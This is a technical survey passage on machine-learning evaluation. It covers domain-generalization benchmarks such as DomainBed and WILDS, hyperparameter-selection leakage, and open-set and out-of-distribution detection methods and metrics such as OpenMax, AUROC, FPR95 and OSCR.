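Information leaks at step 4 if someone chooses among the 20 models by their accuracy on sketches, because that uses labels from a domain that should be unseen. This raises the score even if the models differ only by luck. If their accuracies follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the best of the 20 is on average 1.9 points above the mean.

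The effect can be much larger on Colored MNIST, a version of the handwritten digits in which the label depends on both shape and colour. Shape predicts the label 75% of the time in every domain, while colour predicts it 90% and 80% of the time in two domains and 10% of the time in the third. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out the third domain and tested IRM, a method intended to ignore such unstable cues. Its accuracy was 10.1% when they chose its hyperparameters on the training domains and 65.2% when they chose them on the test domain. For ERM, the accuracies were 10.0% and 30.0%. Models that use colour are more accurate in the training domains than models that use shape, so validation there discards the models that would transfer, and detecting this requires labels from the test domain.

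Studies differ in how strictly they keep the test domain out of model development. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising people's activities from sensor data, mainly selects models using the training domains. It also reports results with selection on the test domain, but does not treat this as a valid way to benchmark. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) excludes the test domain from pretraining as well as from training and tuning.

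Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that information about the test data can leak even when step 4 follows the rules, because researchers may have narrowed the range of hyperparameters after seeing test results. They suggest testing each model on several unseen domains at once. On three domains of NICO++, a dataset of objects in varied surroundings, choosing hyperparameters on the test data raised average accuracy by 1.26 points when they were chosen separately for each domain, and by 0.72 points when all three domains had to share the same ones.

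### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built their testbed, DomainBed, because earlier studies had used different networks, datasets and ways of choosing hyperparameters, which made their scores hard to compare. They ran ERM and eight specialised methods under the same conditions and trained 45,900 networks in total.

Group DRO gives more weight to domains with high error, Mixup trains on blends of images from different domains, and MLDG trains the network to transfer from some training domains to others. CORAL, MMD, DANN and C-DANN train the network to produce features with a similar distribution in every domain. IRM aims to learn features for which the same classifier is best in every domain.

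The table gives average accuracy on the unseen domains, with hyperparameters chosen on the training domains.

| Dataset | Domains | Classes | Images | ERM | Best specialised method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 3 strengths of colour cue | 2 | 70,000 | 52.0% | 52.0% (Group DRO) |
| Rotated MNIST | 6 angles | 10 | 70,000 | 98.0% | 98.1% (several) |
| VLCS | 4 photograph collections | 5 | 10,729 | 77.4% | 78.7% (DANN) |
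| PACS | 4 styles | 7 | 9,991 | 85.7% | 86.0% (CORAL) |
| Office-Home | 4 styles | 65 | 15,588 | 67.5% | 69.0% (Mixup) |
| Terra Incognita | 4 wildlife cameras | 10 | 24,788 | 47.2% | 49.3% (MMD) |
| DomainNet | 6 styles | 345 | 586,575 | 41.2% | 41.8% (MLDG, CORAL) |

The last column makes the specialised methods look better than they are, because it shows the best of eight for each dataset, chosen after the results were known. The best method also differs between datasets. Over all seven datasets, ERM averaged 67.0%, and the others ranged from 65.5% for Group DRO to 67.2% for CORAL.

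Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried two other selection rules, cross-validation and oracle selection. Cross-validation holds out each training domain in turn and picks the hyperparameters that do best on the held-out domains. Under this rule, ERM averaged 63.8% and the best method, MMD, averaged 64.7%. Oracle selection picks the hyperparameters that do best on the test domain. Under this rule, ERM averaged 68.9% and MMD averaged 69.4%. No method beat ERM by more than one point on average under any of the three rules.

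ERM also beat the best published results on four datasets, for example by 85.7% to 84.5% on PACS. This is weaker evidence, because most earlier work on PACS and VLCS used a smaller network. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz list the larger network among the likely reasons for ERM's higher scores, along with careful tuning and stronger data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the pictures).

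In DomainBed's results, ERM's average accuracy is 3.2 points higher when hyperparameters are chosen on familiar domains than when they are chosen by cross-validation over domains, but most of that difference comes from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, the averages are 69.5% and 68.7% respectively. Li and colleagues favour cross-validation, arguing that accuracy on held-out domains is an unbiased estimate of average performance on new domains, while accuracy on familiar domains is too optimistic. They also think that DomainBed's hyperparameter search was too coarse to settle the matter. When they trained linear classifiers on fixed features, which allowed much finer tuning, cross-validation chose better models.

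### What later comparisons found

The finding that nothing clearly beats ERM has only partly held up. Yu and colleagues compared ten algorithms and found that only SWAD, which averages a network's parameters over part of its training, consistently beat ERM. It led by 72.9% to 69.6% after the usual pretraining on labelled ImageNet pictures, and by 69.0% to 65.7% after pretraining without labels. The second comparison matters because labelled pretraining may already have covered the test domain. Another method, Fishr, fell from third place to eighth, below ERM, when the pretraining used no labels.

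Other reported gains shrink when somebody reruns the comparison. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) gives both published and rerun scores for Terra Incognita. A method called IB-ERM leads ERM by 10.3 points in the published scores (56.4% to 46.1%) but by 1.3 points in the rerun (50.3% to 49.0%).

A method's gain may also depend on how much of the network is trained. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports average improvements of 2.1 to 4.2 points on three DomainBed datasets when the pretrained network is frozen and only a small part of the model is trained. When the whole network was trained, with PACS photographs as the unseen domain, the new method scored 95.0% and ERM 95.1%. However, photographs are the easiest PACS domain, so any method has little room to improve on ERM there.

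Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, extended the comparison to models that combine video, sound and other signals. Their benchmark, MMDG-Bench, covers ERM and eight specialised methods on six datasets, and required 7,402 trained networks. They conclude that specialised methods offer only marginal gains, but their own figures are more mixed than that:

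- In judging the sentiment of recorded speech, the best method beat ERM by 66.6% to 65.6%.
- On HAC, which shows humans, animals and cartoon figures performing the same actions, the best score with video and sound was 71.0%, against 68.9% for ERM.
- On cooking videos from EPIC-Kitchens, again with video and sound, it was 64.9% against 59.8%.
- In diagnosing motor faults, it was 78.2% against 69.9%.

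The last two leads are more than marginal, but the finding that no method is best everywhere is better supported. MBCD, the best method in that EPIC-Kitchens comparison, came last on motor faults, slightly below ERM.

It is also unclear how much it helps to train on more domains. In Dong and colleagues' tests on motor faults, every method trained on one particular operating condition alone scored between 2% and 18% on another. With three training conditions, the methods scored 71% to 84% on the same target. But *REVELIO* (2025), which estimates a person's task load, found that training on several domains was significantly better than training on the best single domain in only one of eight comparisons.

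### WILDS and the ImageNet test sets

Researchers using the DomainBed datasets can vary which domain is left out of training, while other benchmarks fix the training and test data. WILDS is a collection of such fixed benchmarks, with shifts that occur in practice. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses six of them. The test data are wildlife pictures from new cameras (iWildCam), satellite images from other years and regions (FMoW), tissue slides from another hospital (Camelyon17), cell images from new laboratory batches (RxRx1), product reviews by other customers (Amazon), and online comments that mention particular demographic groups (CivilComments).

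Other tests use classifiers trained on ImageNet and change only the test pictures. The descriptions below draw on *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026), *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) and *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021).

| Test set | What changes | Size |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | new photographs, collected as nearly as possible in the original way | 10,000 in each of three versions, 1,000 classes |
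| ImageNet-C | the original validation pictures with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and snow | 50,000 for each kind and strength, 1,000 classes |
| ImageNet-R | style: paintings, embroidery, toys and other renditions | 30,000, 200 classes |
| ImageNet-Sketch | style: black-and-white drawings | about 50,000, 1,000 classes |
| ImageNet-A | difficulty: unmodified photographs that a classifier got wrong | 7,500, 200 classes |
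| ObjectNet | backgrounds, rotations and camera angles, varied on purpose | 50,000, 313 classes, of which ImageNet has 113 |

Results on one of these tests may not carry over to another. Yu and colleagues tried ten ways of predicting a model's accuracy on unlabelled test data. Most worked well for artificial corruptions like those in ImageNet-C but poorly for natural shifts. In MMDG-Bench, blurring the video dropped one method from second place to seventh.

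Test results depend on how the pictures are chosen, as ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A show. ImageNet-V2 was an attempt to repeat the original ImageNet selection, but ImageNet classifiers still scored 11 to 14 points lower on it, according to *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019). ImageNet-A contains only user-uploaded photographs that a standard network, ResNet-50, misclassified with high confidence. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) explains that this filter removes pictures a model can get right with a simple spurious cue. For example, it would probably remove a photograph of a cow in a pasture.

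*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-A, on which DenseNet-121 scored about 2%, some 90 points below its ordinary accuracy. The images had been selected because a different network misclassified them, so the result shows that networks share weaknesses, but not how much accuracy falls in a naturally occurring new domain. Scores rose quickly. *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* reports 10.2% for a larger network trained on ImageNet and 61.0% for the largest model trained on Instagram pictures. Developers still use ImageNet variants as tests. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) cites its results on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R as evidence of strong OOD generalisation.

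Current general-purpose models still score lower on the out-of-distribution questions in newer tests. *AdaLoop* (2026) evaluated several on VisRO, a set of 24 visual tasks such as jigsaws and paper folding. Accuracy fell from 92.6% on the in-distribution questions to 80.6% on the out-of-distribution ones for GPT-6 Astra, from 87.6% to 73.0% for Gemini 4 Argon, and from 71.3% to 48.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. However, these models were not trained on VisRO, so neither set of questions was designed to match their training distribution, and the out-of-distribution set may simply be harder.

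### Average accuracy, worst domain and drop

Suppose two models identify animals at familiar cameras and at four new ones.

| | Familiar cameras | Four new cameras | Average of new | Worst of new | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 95% | 92%, 90%, 88%, 50% | 80% | 50% | 15 points |
| Model 2 | 84% | 80%, 78%, 76%, 70% | 76% | 70% | 8 points |

Model 1 has the higher average accuracy. Model 2 has the better worst-domain accuracy and the smaller drop from familiar to new cameras.

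Average accuracy corresponds to the average-case aim and suits someone who will run many cameras and can accept failure at a few. Someone with a single camera, which might turn out like the fourth one, should care more about the worst domain. But the worst of four tested domains can still be far better than the worst that $\mathcal{E}$ can produce. Li and colleagues connect the two aims through the spread between domains. With probability at least $1-\kappa$, a randomly drawn domain satisfies

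$$L_p(f)\le L^{\mathcal{E}}(f)+\sqrt{\frac{1-\kappa}{\kappa}\,\mathrm{Var}_{q\sim\mathcal{E}}\left[L_q(f)\right]}.$$

If the mean and spread of error rates on the four new cameras were the true values, at least nine in ten cameras would have an error rate of at most 72% with Model 1 and 35% with Model 2.

Averages have also hidden poor results on single domains in real experiments. ERM's 52.0% accuracy on Colored MNIST is the mean of 72.7%, 73.2% and 10.0% on its three domains. In *REVELIO*, holding a domain out of training lowered the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.09 for three domains and by 0.47 to 0.48 for the fourth, a driving application.

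Worst-domain figures are noisier than averages. On PACS, MLDG had higher average accuracy than IRM (84.8% against 84.4%) but lower accuracy on the worst domain (74.4% against 77.6%). The standard errors of the worst-domain figures are 2.0 and 0.9 points respectively, so the reversal could be chance. The worst group may also be very small. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu and colleagues use a subgroup of only 180 pictures from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. With so few pictures, two standard deviations of sampling error in accuracy can be as much as 7.5 points.

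The drop from in-distribution to out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy indicates how far an ordinary test overstates accuracy in other domains, but a weak model can also have a small drop. For example, if half the animals in every domain are cows, a classifier that labels every animal a cow scores 50% in each domain and has no drop. Models with higher in-distribution accuracy usually also have higher OOD accuracy, so some researchers report effective robustness, which is the amount by which a model's OOD accuracy exceeds what its in-distribution accuracy would predict.

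Whether the gap appears to shrink or grow can also depend on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. In the wildlife experiment by Beery and colleagues, cropping the pictures reduced the difference in error between new and familiar cameras from 22 points to 12, but increased the ratio of new-camera error to familiar-camera error from 2.2 to 2.5.

A low score in a new domain may also mean that the domain is hard for any model. To check this, Dong and colleagues trained reference models on the target domains. Among the three kitchens in EPIC-Kitchens, ERM with video and sound had its lowest accuracy in the first, at 57.5%, but the reference model reached only 60.2% there. In the third kitchen, ERM scored 60.7% and the reference model 76.8%. The change of domain therefore lowered accuracy by 2.7 percentage points in the first kitchen and 16.1 in the third.

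## How open-set recognition is defined and scored

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues gave the first formal definition of open-set recognition in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013). A linear classifier that separates cows from other animals with a flat boundary labels everything on one side "cow", however far an input lies from any cow in the training set. Scheirer and colleagues call the region far from all training data *open space* and argue that there is no good basis for assigning a known class there.

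### Open space risk

Let $f(x)=1$ where the classifier recognises the class of interest and $f(x)=0$ elsewhere. Let $S_o$ be a large ball around the training data, and $\mathcal{O}$ the open space inside it. The *open space risk* is

$$R_{\mathcal O}(f)=\frac{\int_{\mathcal O} f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx},$$

the share of the territory labelled "cow" that is open space.

Suppose two features describe each picture, the training data lie within a distance of 1 from the centre, and the large ball, here a disc, has a radius of 10. A straight boundary through the centre assigns half of the disc to "cow", an area of $50\pi$. Only $0.5\pi$ of that is near training data, so the risk is 99%. A classifier that accepts only points within a distance of 2 covers an area of $4\pi$, of which $3\pi$ is open space, so its risk is 75%. With $d$ features, the straight boundary's risk is $1-(1/10)^d$, which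 rises as features are added.

Shrinking the accepted region lowers this risk but eventually cuts off unusual cows. Scheirer and colleagues therefore define open-set recognition as finding the $f$ that minimises

$$R_{\mathcal O}(f)+\lambda_r R_{\mathcal E}(f),$$

where $R_{\mathcal E}$ is the error on the training data and $\lambda_r$ sets its weight. A classifier that memorised the training pictures and rejected everything else would score zero on both terms, so the definition is only useful if $f$ has to come from some restricted family.

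Their own method, the "1-vs-set machine", adds a second flat boundary parallel to the first and accepts only the slab between the two. They argue that a slab has negligible risk because the share of a ball that it fills approaches zero as the ball grows. But the ratio above compares open space with the labelled region, not with the ball, and most of an endless slab is far from the data, so its risk still approaches 100%.

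Later work changed what the ratio measures. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2016) argues for measuring distance in a network's features instead of in pixels. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaces volume with probability, so the risk becomes the share of accepted inputs that are unknown, with known and unknown inputs weighted equally. A classifier that accepts 95% of known inputs and 30% of unknown ones has a risk of $0.30/(0.30+0.95)$, or 24%. Researchers can estimate this risk on a test set, but only for the unknowns it includes.

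### Openness

Scheirer and colleagues also proposed a measure of how open a test is:

$$\text{openness}=1-\sqrt{\frac{2N_{\text{train}}}{N_{\text{test}}+N_{\text{target}}}}.$$

The three numbers are counts of the classes used in training, the classes that appear in the test, and the classes the system has to identify. With 6 known classes in a test of 10 classes, openness is $1-\sqrt{12/16}$, or 13.4%. With 20 known classes in a test of 200, it is $1-\sqrt{40/220}$, or 57.4%.

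The formula can give a negative openness when a system has to identify only some of its training classes. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, give the example of 3 target classes, 10 training classes and 15 test classes. They replace $N_{\text{target}}$ with $N_{\text{train}}$, which gives an openness of 10.6% in this example.

More seriously, openness does not account for how much the unknown classes resemble the known ones. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, tested classifiers trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Increasing the number of random unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 raised openness from 18% to 59% but lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 points. Replacing 1,000 unknown classes that were dissimilar to the known ones with 1,000 similar ones lowered AUROC by 5 to 6 points, with no change in openness.

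### Scores from an ordinary classifier

The simplest novelty scores need no special training. A network's last layer produces one number per class, called a *logit*, and softmax computes the probabilities from the logits $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_K$:

$$p_j=\frac{e^{\ell_j}}{\sum_k e^{\ell_k}}.$$

Suppose the cow and camel classifier gives one picture the logits (10, 8) and another (2, 0). In the table, a higher score means a more novel input.

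| Rule | Novelty score | Logits (10, 8) | Logits (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | $1-\max_j p_j$ | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Maximum logit | $-\max_j \ell_j$ | −10 | −2 |
| Energy | $-\log\sum_j e^{\ell_j}$ | −10.13 | −2.13 |

Softmax gives "cow" a probability of $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 88%, in both cases, because it depends only on the difference between the logits. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) states the general result that adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. The maximum logit and the energy both still distinguish a strong match from a weak one.

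That difference is often informative, because pictures of unknown classes tend to produce weaker features, and hence lower logits, than pictures of known ones. But the maximum logit ignores the other logits, so it gives (10, 8) and (10, −5) the same score, although the first picture looks almost as much like a camel as a cow. De la Jara and colleagues call the strength of the best match *level* and how far that match stands out from the rest *sharpness*. In general, neither can be calculated from the other.

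*Mahalanobis distance* uses the features that feed the last layer. For each class $c$, one computes the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of its training pictures, along with a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how features vary within classes. The novelty score of a picture with features $h$ is its squared distance from the nearest class:

$$\min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c).$$

The matrix gives less weight to deviations in directions where known pictures vary a lot. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 3, a deviation of 3 adds 9 to the score along the first feature and 1 along the second.

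### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult's method, OpenMax, gives the classifier an extra class called "unknown". It works as follows:

1. Run the training pictures through the network, keep those it labels correctly, and average their logits to get one mean vector per class.
2. Measure how far each of these pictures lies from its class mean, and fit a Weibull distribution to the largest distances (the 20 largest in their experiments). The Weibull is a standard model for extreme values, so the fit describes how far a genuine cow can stray from the average cow.
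3. For a new picture, take the $\alpha$ classes with the highest logits. For the class ranked $i$-th, at distance $d$ from its mean, compute the Weibull probability $F_i(d)=1-e^{-((d-\tau_i)/\lambda_i)^{\kappa_i}}$, where $\tau_i$, $\lambda_i$ and $\kappa_i$ come from the fit. Then multiply that class's logit by $\omega_i=1-\frac{\alpha-i}{\alpha}F_i(d)$.
4. Add up the amounts removed and make the sum the logit of "unknown".
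5. Apply softmax to the revised logits. Reject the picture if "unknown" wins or if the winner's probability is below a threshold.

For example, suppose $\alpha=10$ and the top class has a logit of 10, but the picture is so far from the class mean that $F_1=0.9$. Then $\omega_1=0.19$, so the class keeps 1.9 and "unknown" receives 8.1. (The printed algorithm has $1-F$ in place of $F$, which would penalise typical pictures, but the accompanying text describes the version above.)

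Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an early deep network, using 50,000 ImageNet pictures, 15,000 pictures from discarded ImageNet classes, and 15,000 "fooling" images, which are artificial patterns that people can't recognise but that networks label with near certainty. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than softmax did with its best threshold, and it did particularly well on the fooling images. It has more trouble with unknown classes that closely resemble a known one. For example, an unfamiliar species of shark may produce logits close to those of a familiar one, which is why step 5 keeps a threshold on the winner's probability.

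### Training against stand-ins for the unknown

Other methods change how the network is trained. In *reciprocal point learning*, the network learns one point per class that represents everything the class is not. A picture's probability of being a cow rises with its distance from the "not a cow" point. An unknown animal should lie fairly close to all the points, so the method labels a picture novel if its largest distance from any of them is small. Vaze and colleagues tested a version called ARPL and an extension, ARPL+CS, which also generates artificial "confusing samples" and trains the network to place them equally far from every reciprocal point.

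*Outlier exposure* uses real pictures of other things. To the usual loss on known classes it adds a penalty on these outliers:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\left[-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x)\right].$$

The second term is smallest when the network spreads its probability evenly, so the cow and camel classifier learns to assign 50% to each class when given an image of a lorry. This training is meant to make it do the same for a horse.

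Whether outlier exposure helps depends on the outliers. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* reports that it raised the average AUROC of a CIFAR-10 classifier from 93.4% to 98.6% on six sets of unknown pictures, but often lowered performance on larger tests. For a classifier of bird species facing similar unknown species, AUROC fell from 79.3% with ordinary training to 73.8% with pictures of places as outliers, and to 70.3% with a broad collection of web photographs. The paper attributes much of the success on small benchmarks to outliers that resembled the test unknowns. In an extreme case, the outliers include classes from the test, so those classes are no longer unknown. Zhang and colleagues found such an overlap in the first version of their own benchmark and removed it.

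### Better classifiers as better detectors

Vaze and colleagues asked how much of the reported progress came from methods designed for open-set recognition, and how much from better classifiers. They trained a small network in three ways (ordinary training, ARPL and ARPL+CS) on the benchmarks then in common use, with five splits into known and unknown classes for each benchmark. Across methods and datasets, accuracy on the known classes correlated with AUROC at 0.95.

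This figure probably overstates the relationship, because it pools datasets of very different difficulty. Handwritten digits, for example, are easy both to classify and to tell apart from unknown digits, and such differences between datasets are enough to produce some correlation. The ImageNet experiment avoids this problem by keeping the data fixed and varying the network. The correlation was 0.88 when the unknown classes resembled the known ones and 0.63 when they did not. Among ResNets alone, it was at least 0.99 in both cases.

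One proposed explanation for the link between accuracy on known classes and detection of unknown ones is calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for instance, its 80%-confident predictions are right 80% of the time. The argument is that more accurate classifiers should be better calibrated, which would make low confidence a better sign of an unknown class. However, calibration describes only predictions on the known classes, so a well-calibrated classifier could still be confident when shown an unknown class, such as a horse.

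The practical finding is better supported than the explanation. Vaze and colleagues trained the ordinary baseline for longer, with stronger data augmentation and *label smoothing*, which sets the target for the correct class slightly below 100%. The table shows AUROC in per cent, with each benchmark's openness in brackets. CIFAR+50 has four known classes and 50 unknown ones.

| Method | CIFAR-10 (13%) | CIFAR+50 (63%) | TinyImageNet (57%) | Average of six benchmarks |
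|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline, as earlier work reported it | 67.7 | 80.5 | 57.7 | 79.0 |
| ARPL+CS, as published | 91.0 | 95.1 | 78.2 | 93.0 |
| Softmax baseline, better training | 90.1 | 94.0 | 82.7 | 92.8 |
| Maximum logit, better training | 93.6 | 96.5 | 83.0 | 94.6 |
| ARPL+CS, better training | 93.9 | 96.7 | 82.5 | 94.5 |

The strengthened baseline gained 15.6 points on average, 13.9 from better training and only 1.7 from replacing softmax with the maximum logit. ARPL+CS no longer had an advantage over this baseline when given the same training improvements. The table also confirms that openness is a poor guide to difficulty, since every method did better on CIFAR+50 than on CIFAR-10, which is much less open.

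### The Semantic Shift Benchmark

The old benchmarks have another weakness. In one, a classifier learns to recognise aeroplanes, cars, ships and lorries, and then has to reject bees, porcupines and babies. It might reject them by their textures or colours without having learned what distinguishes one kind of vehicle from another.

Vaze and colleagues designed the Semantic Shift Benchmark to make this less likely. Three of its four parts each cover one type of class, either bird species, car models or aircraft variants. In the bird part, a classifier learns 100 species and has to reject 100 others. Each species has a profile based on 312 annotated attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast, and the test is harder when an unknown species' profile is closer to that of a known one. The fourth part takes unknown classes from the wider ImageNet collection and ranks them by distance from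 the 1,000 standard classes in a tree of concepts.

The maximum logit achieved an AUROC of 88.3% on the easy birds and 79.3% on the harder ones, compared with 83.5% and 75.5% for ARPL. On ImageNet, ARPL did slightly better, with 79.3% against 78.7% on the easy classes and 74.0% against 72.8% on the hard ones.

### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a deployed system uses only one. The *false-positive rate at 95% recall* (FPR95) is usually the share of unknown inputs that a system accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known inputs, so lower is better. Zhang and colleagues instead treat the unknowns as the positive class, which makes FPR95 the share of known inputs that the system rejects when it rejects 95% of unknown ones.

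A detector can have a high AUROC but a poor FPR95. If the novelty scores of knowns and unknowns follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 80% implies that the system accepts 68% of unknowns at the threshold that accepts 95% of knowns. At an AUROC of 90% it still accepts 43% of unknowns, and at 95% it accepts 25%. The relation depends on the shape of the score distributions. If a detector scores nine in ten unknowns as more novel than every known input and the rest as less novel than every known input, its AUROC is also 90%, but its FPR95 is only 10%.

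Neither measure reflects how common unknowns are. If one input in 1,000 is unknown and the system rejects 5% of known inputs, it rejects about 50 known inputs for every unknown input it could catch. When one group is very rare, *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (2025) prefers the area under the precision–recall curve, which reflects the share of flagged inputs that were flagged correctly.

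AUROC also does not measure whether accepted inputs are labelled correctly, which the *open-set classification rate* (OSCR) takes into account. OSCR is the area under a curve that plots, for every threshold, the share of known inputs that the system both accepts and labels correctly against the share of unknown inputs it accepts. It equals the probability that a random known input is labelled correctly and has a lower novelty score than a random unknown input.

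In the earlier example, the known animals had novelty scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, and the horses had scores of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8. The horse scored higher in nine of the twelve pairs, which gave an AUROC of 0.75. If the classifier mislabels only the known animal at 0.2, three of those nine pairs no longer count, and OSCR is 0.50. If it mislabels only the one at 0.7, one pair is lost, and OSCR is 0.67. Accuracy and AUROC are the same in both cases, but the second classifier is more useful because its mistake is on an animal it was more likely to reject anyway.

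AUROC and OSCR can rank real systems differently. *SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two systems on the easy bird test. The first had the higher AUROC, at 80.6% against 79.1%, but the second labelled more of the known birds correctly, at 75.4% against 72.3%, and had the higher OSCR, at 65.2% against 63.8%. *What Remains OOD?* (2026) lists two other measures that combine labelling with rejection, OpenAUC and OpenworldAUC.

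### Results up to 2024

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* tested methods from both fields on each other's benchmarks and found that methods that did well on one field's benchmarks tended to do well on the other's. On small datasets, the maximum logit and energy scores beat softmax by about one point. On larger datasets, all three averaged 80.7% at detecting new classes, and the logit-based scores led only at detecting covariate shift, by over two points. The signal that softmax discards may therefore be less useful for recognising new classes than the results on small datasets suggested.

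Zhang and colleagues tested about 40 methods and divided the unknowns into "near" and "far" from the known classes. The table shows some of their AUROC results in per cent.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Maximum logit | 87.5 | 76.5 | 89.6 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
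| OpenMax | 87.6 | 74.8 | 89.3 |
| ARPL | 87.4 | 76.3 | 85.5 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.2 | 95.7 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8 | not tested | not tested |

No method was best on every dataset. ASH, which removes most of a late layer's activations before computing a score, was the best of these on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues sorted the ImageNet unknowns into near and far by how hard they were to detect, so the sorting itself produces some of the gap between the last two columns. The best result on ImageNet's near unknowns, 82.2%, came from combining ASH with AugMix, a data augmentation method.

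Their results also show limits to the rule that better classifiers are better detectors. Two transformers had an accuracy of about 81% on ImageNet, compared with 76% for a ResNet, but were not clearly better at detecting unknowns. Most methods lost more than 10 points on near unknowns when they also had to accept pictures of known classes in new styles.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

In October 2026, Bahavan and colleagues reported results on the Semantic Shift Benchmark. They built on methods that train a network to place pictures on a sphere, with each class in a compact cluster. Their new rule applies less label smoothing to pictures that resemble a rival class, so training pulls them harder towards their own class. Using maximum softmax probability as the score, their best system had an AUROC of 81.8% on easy unknown birds and 72.6% on hard ones, compared with 73.2% and 68.4% for ordinary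 training. The new smoothing rule contributed only 1.1 and 0.4 points of these gains. These AUROCs are lower than those Vaze and colleagues reported in 2021, but the starting networks differed, and the newer system was also less accurate on known birds (77.3% against 86.2%).

Much recent work relies on vision-language models such as CLIP, which can classify pictures without training on the task. As *TINS* (2026) sets out, CLIP turns a picture into a vector $v$ and each class name into a vector $t_i$, and the probability of class $i$ is

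$$p_i=\frac{\exp(v^\top t_i/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(v^\top t_j/\tau)},$$

where $\tau$ is a constant. Maximum softmax probability then works as before, and in this setting it goes by the name MCM. A method called NegLabel adds *negative labels*, thousands of words far in meaning from the known classes, and treats a picture as unknown if it matches those words better than the class names. CLIP may have seen the "unknown" classes during its own training, so these results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

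With ImageNet as the known classes, *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 94.8% and an FPR95 of 23.8% for NegLabel on four older sets of unknowns. Detection is worse on harder unknowns. *ClusterMine* (2025) reports an AUROC of 84.0% and an FPR95 of 58.0% for the maximum logit of a large CLIP model on NINCO, a hand-checked set of near unknowns. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) presents a method that chooses negative labels more carefully. It reaches an AUROC of 84.2% and an FPR95 of 60.9% on NINCO, and 80.2% and 70.0% on the hard ImageNet classes from the Semantic Shift Benchmark. Its average AUROC over these two sets is 82.2%, the same as the best result on near unknowns in OpenOOD v1.5.

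Some results look almost perfect. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) uses a multimodal language model, which processes pictures and text, and reports an average AUROC of 99.6% and an FPR95 of 4.3% with birds, cars, food or pets as the known classes. But such tests may be easy, since CLIP's plain maximum logit had an FPR95 of only 2% in De la Jara and colleagues' experiments with birds as the known classes.

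De la Jara and colleagues checked whether the best detector on one dataset stays the best on others. They tested seven detectors with 17 sets of known classes, and every detector had an FPR95 above 80% on at least one set. On the birds, where level separates known from unknown almost perfectly, MCM's FPR95 was 23% and the maximum logit's was 2%. On ImageNet, sharpness was more informative and MCM did better. NegLabel improved on MCM by 13.1 points on ImageNet but was 38.4 points worse on handwritten digits, which were a poor match for its negative labels. Changing the vision-language model changed the best detector in 7 of 13 settings.

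The remedy computes the original score, the level and the sharpness, converts each to a percentile among known pictures, and scores the picture by the lowest of the three. A picture is then accepted as known only if all three percentiles are high enough. This lowered MCM's average FPR95 from 42.6% to 30.5%.

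## Whether a classifier can tell that an input is new

Most novelty scores come from a classifier whose training covered only the known classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that no choice of score can turn such a classifier into a reliable detector of new classes. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Training rewards a classifier only for telling its known classes apart. It has no incentive to learn what separates all of them from everything else.
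2. Scores computed from the classifier therefore measure how unusual an input's features are (Mahalanobis distance) or how unsure the classifier is about which known label to give (maximum softmax probability and other logit-based scores).
3. Neither of these is novelty. A new object can have ordinary features and get a confident label, and a familiar one can look unusual or fit two labels at once.
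4. Some errors will therefore remain whatever the score, unless information about the unknown classes comes from elsewhere.

For example, a classifier of cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one of the two if the aeroplane shares a feature that separates them. If the classifier recognises dogs by their long snouts, it might label the aeroplane a dog because of its long nose.

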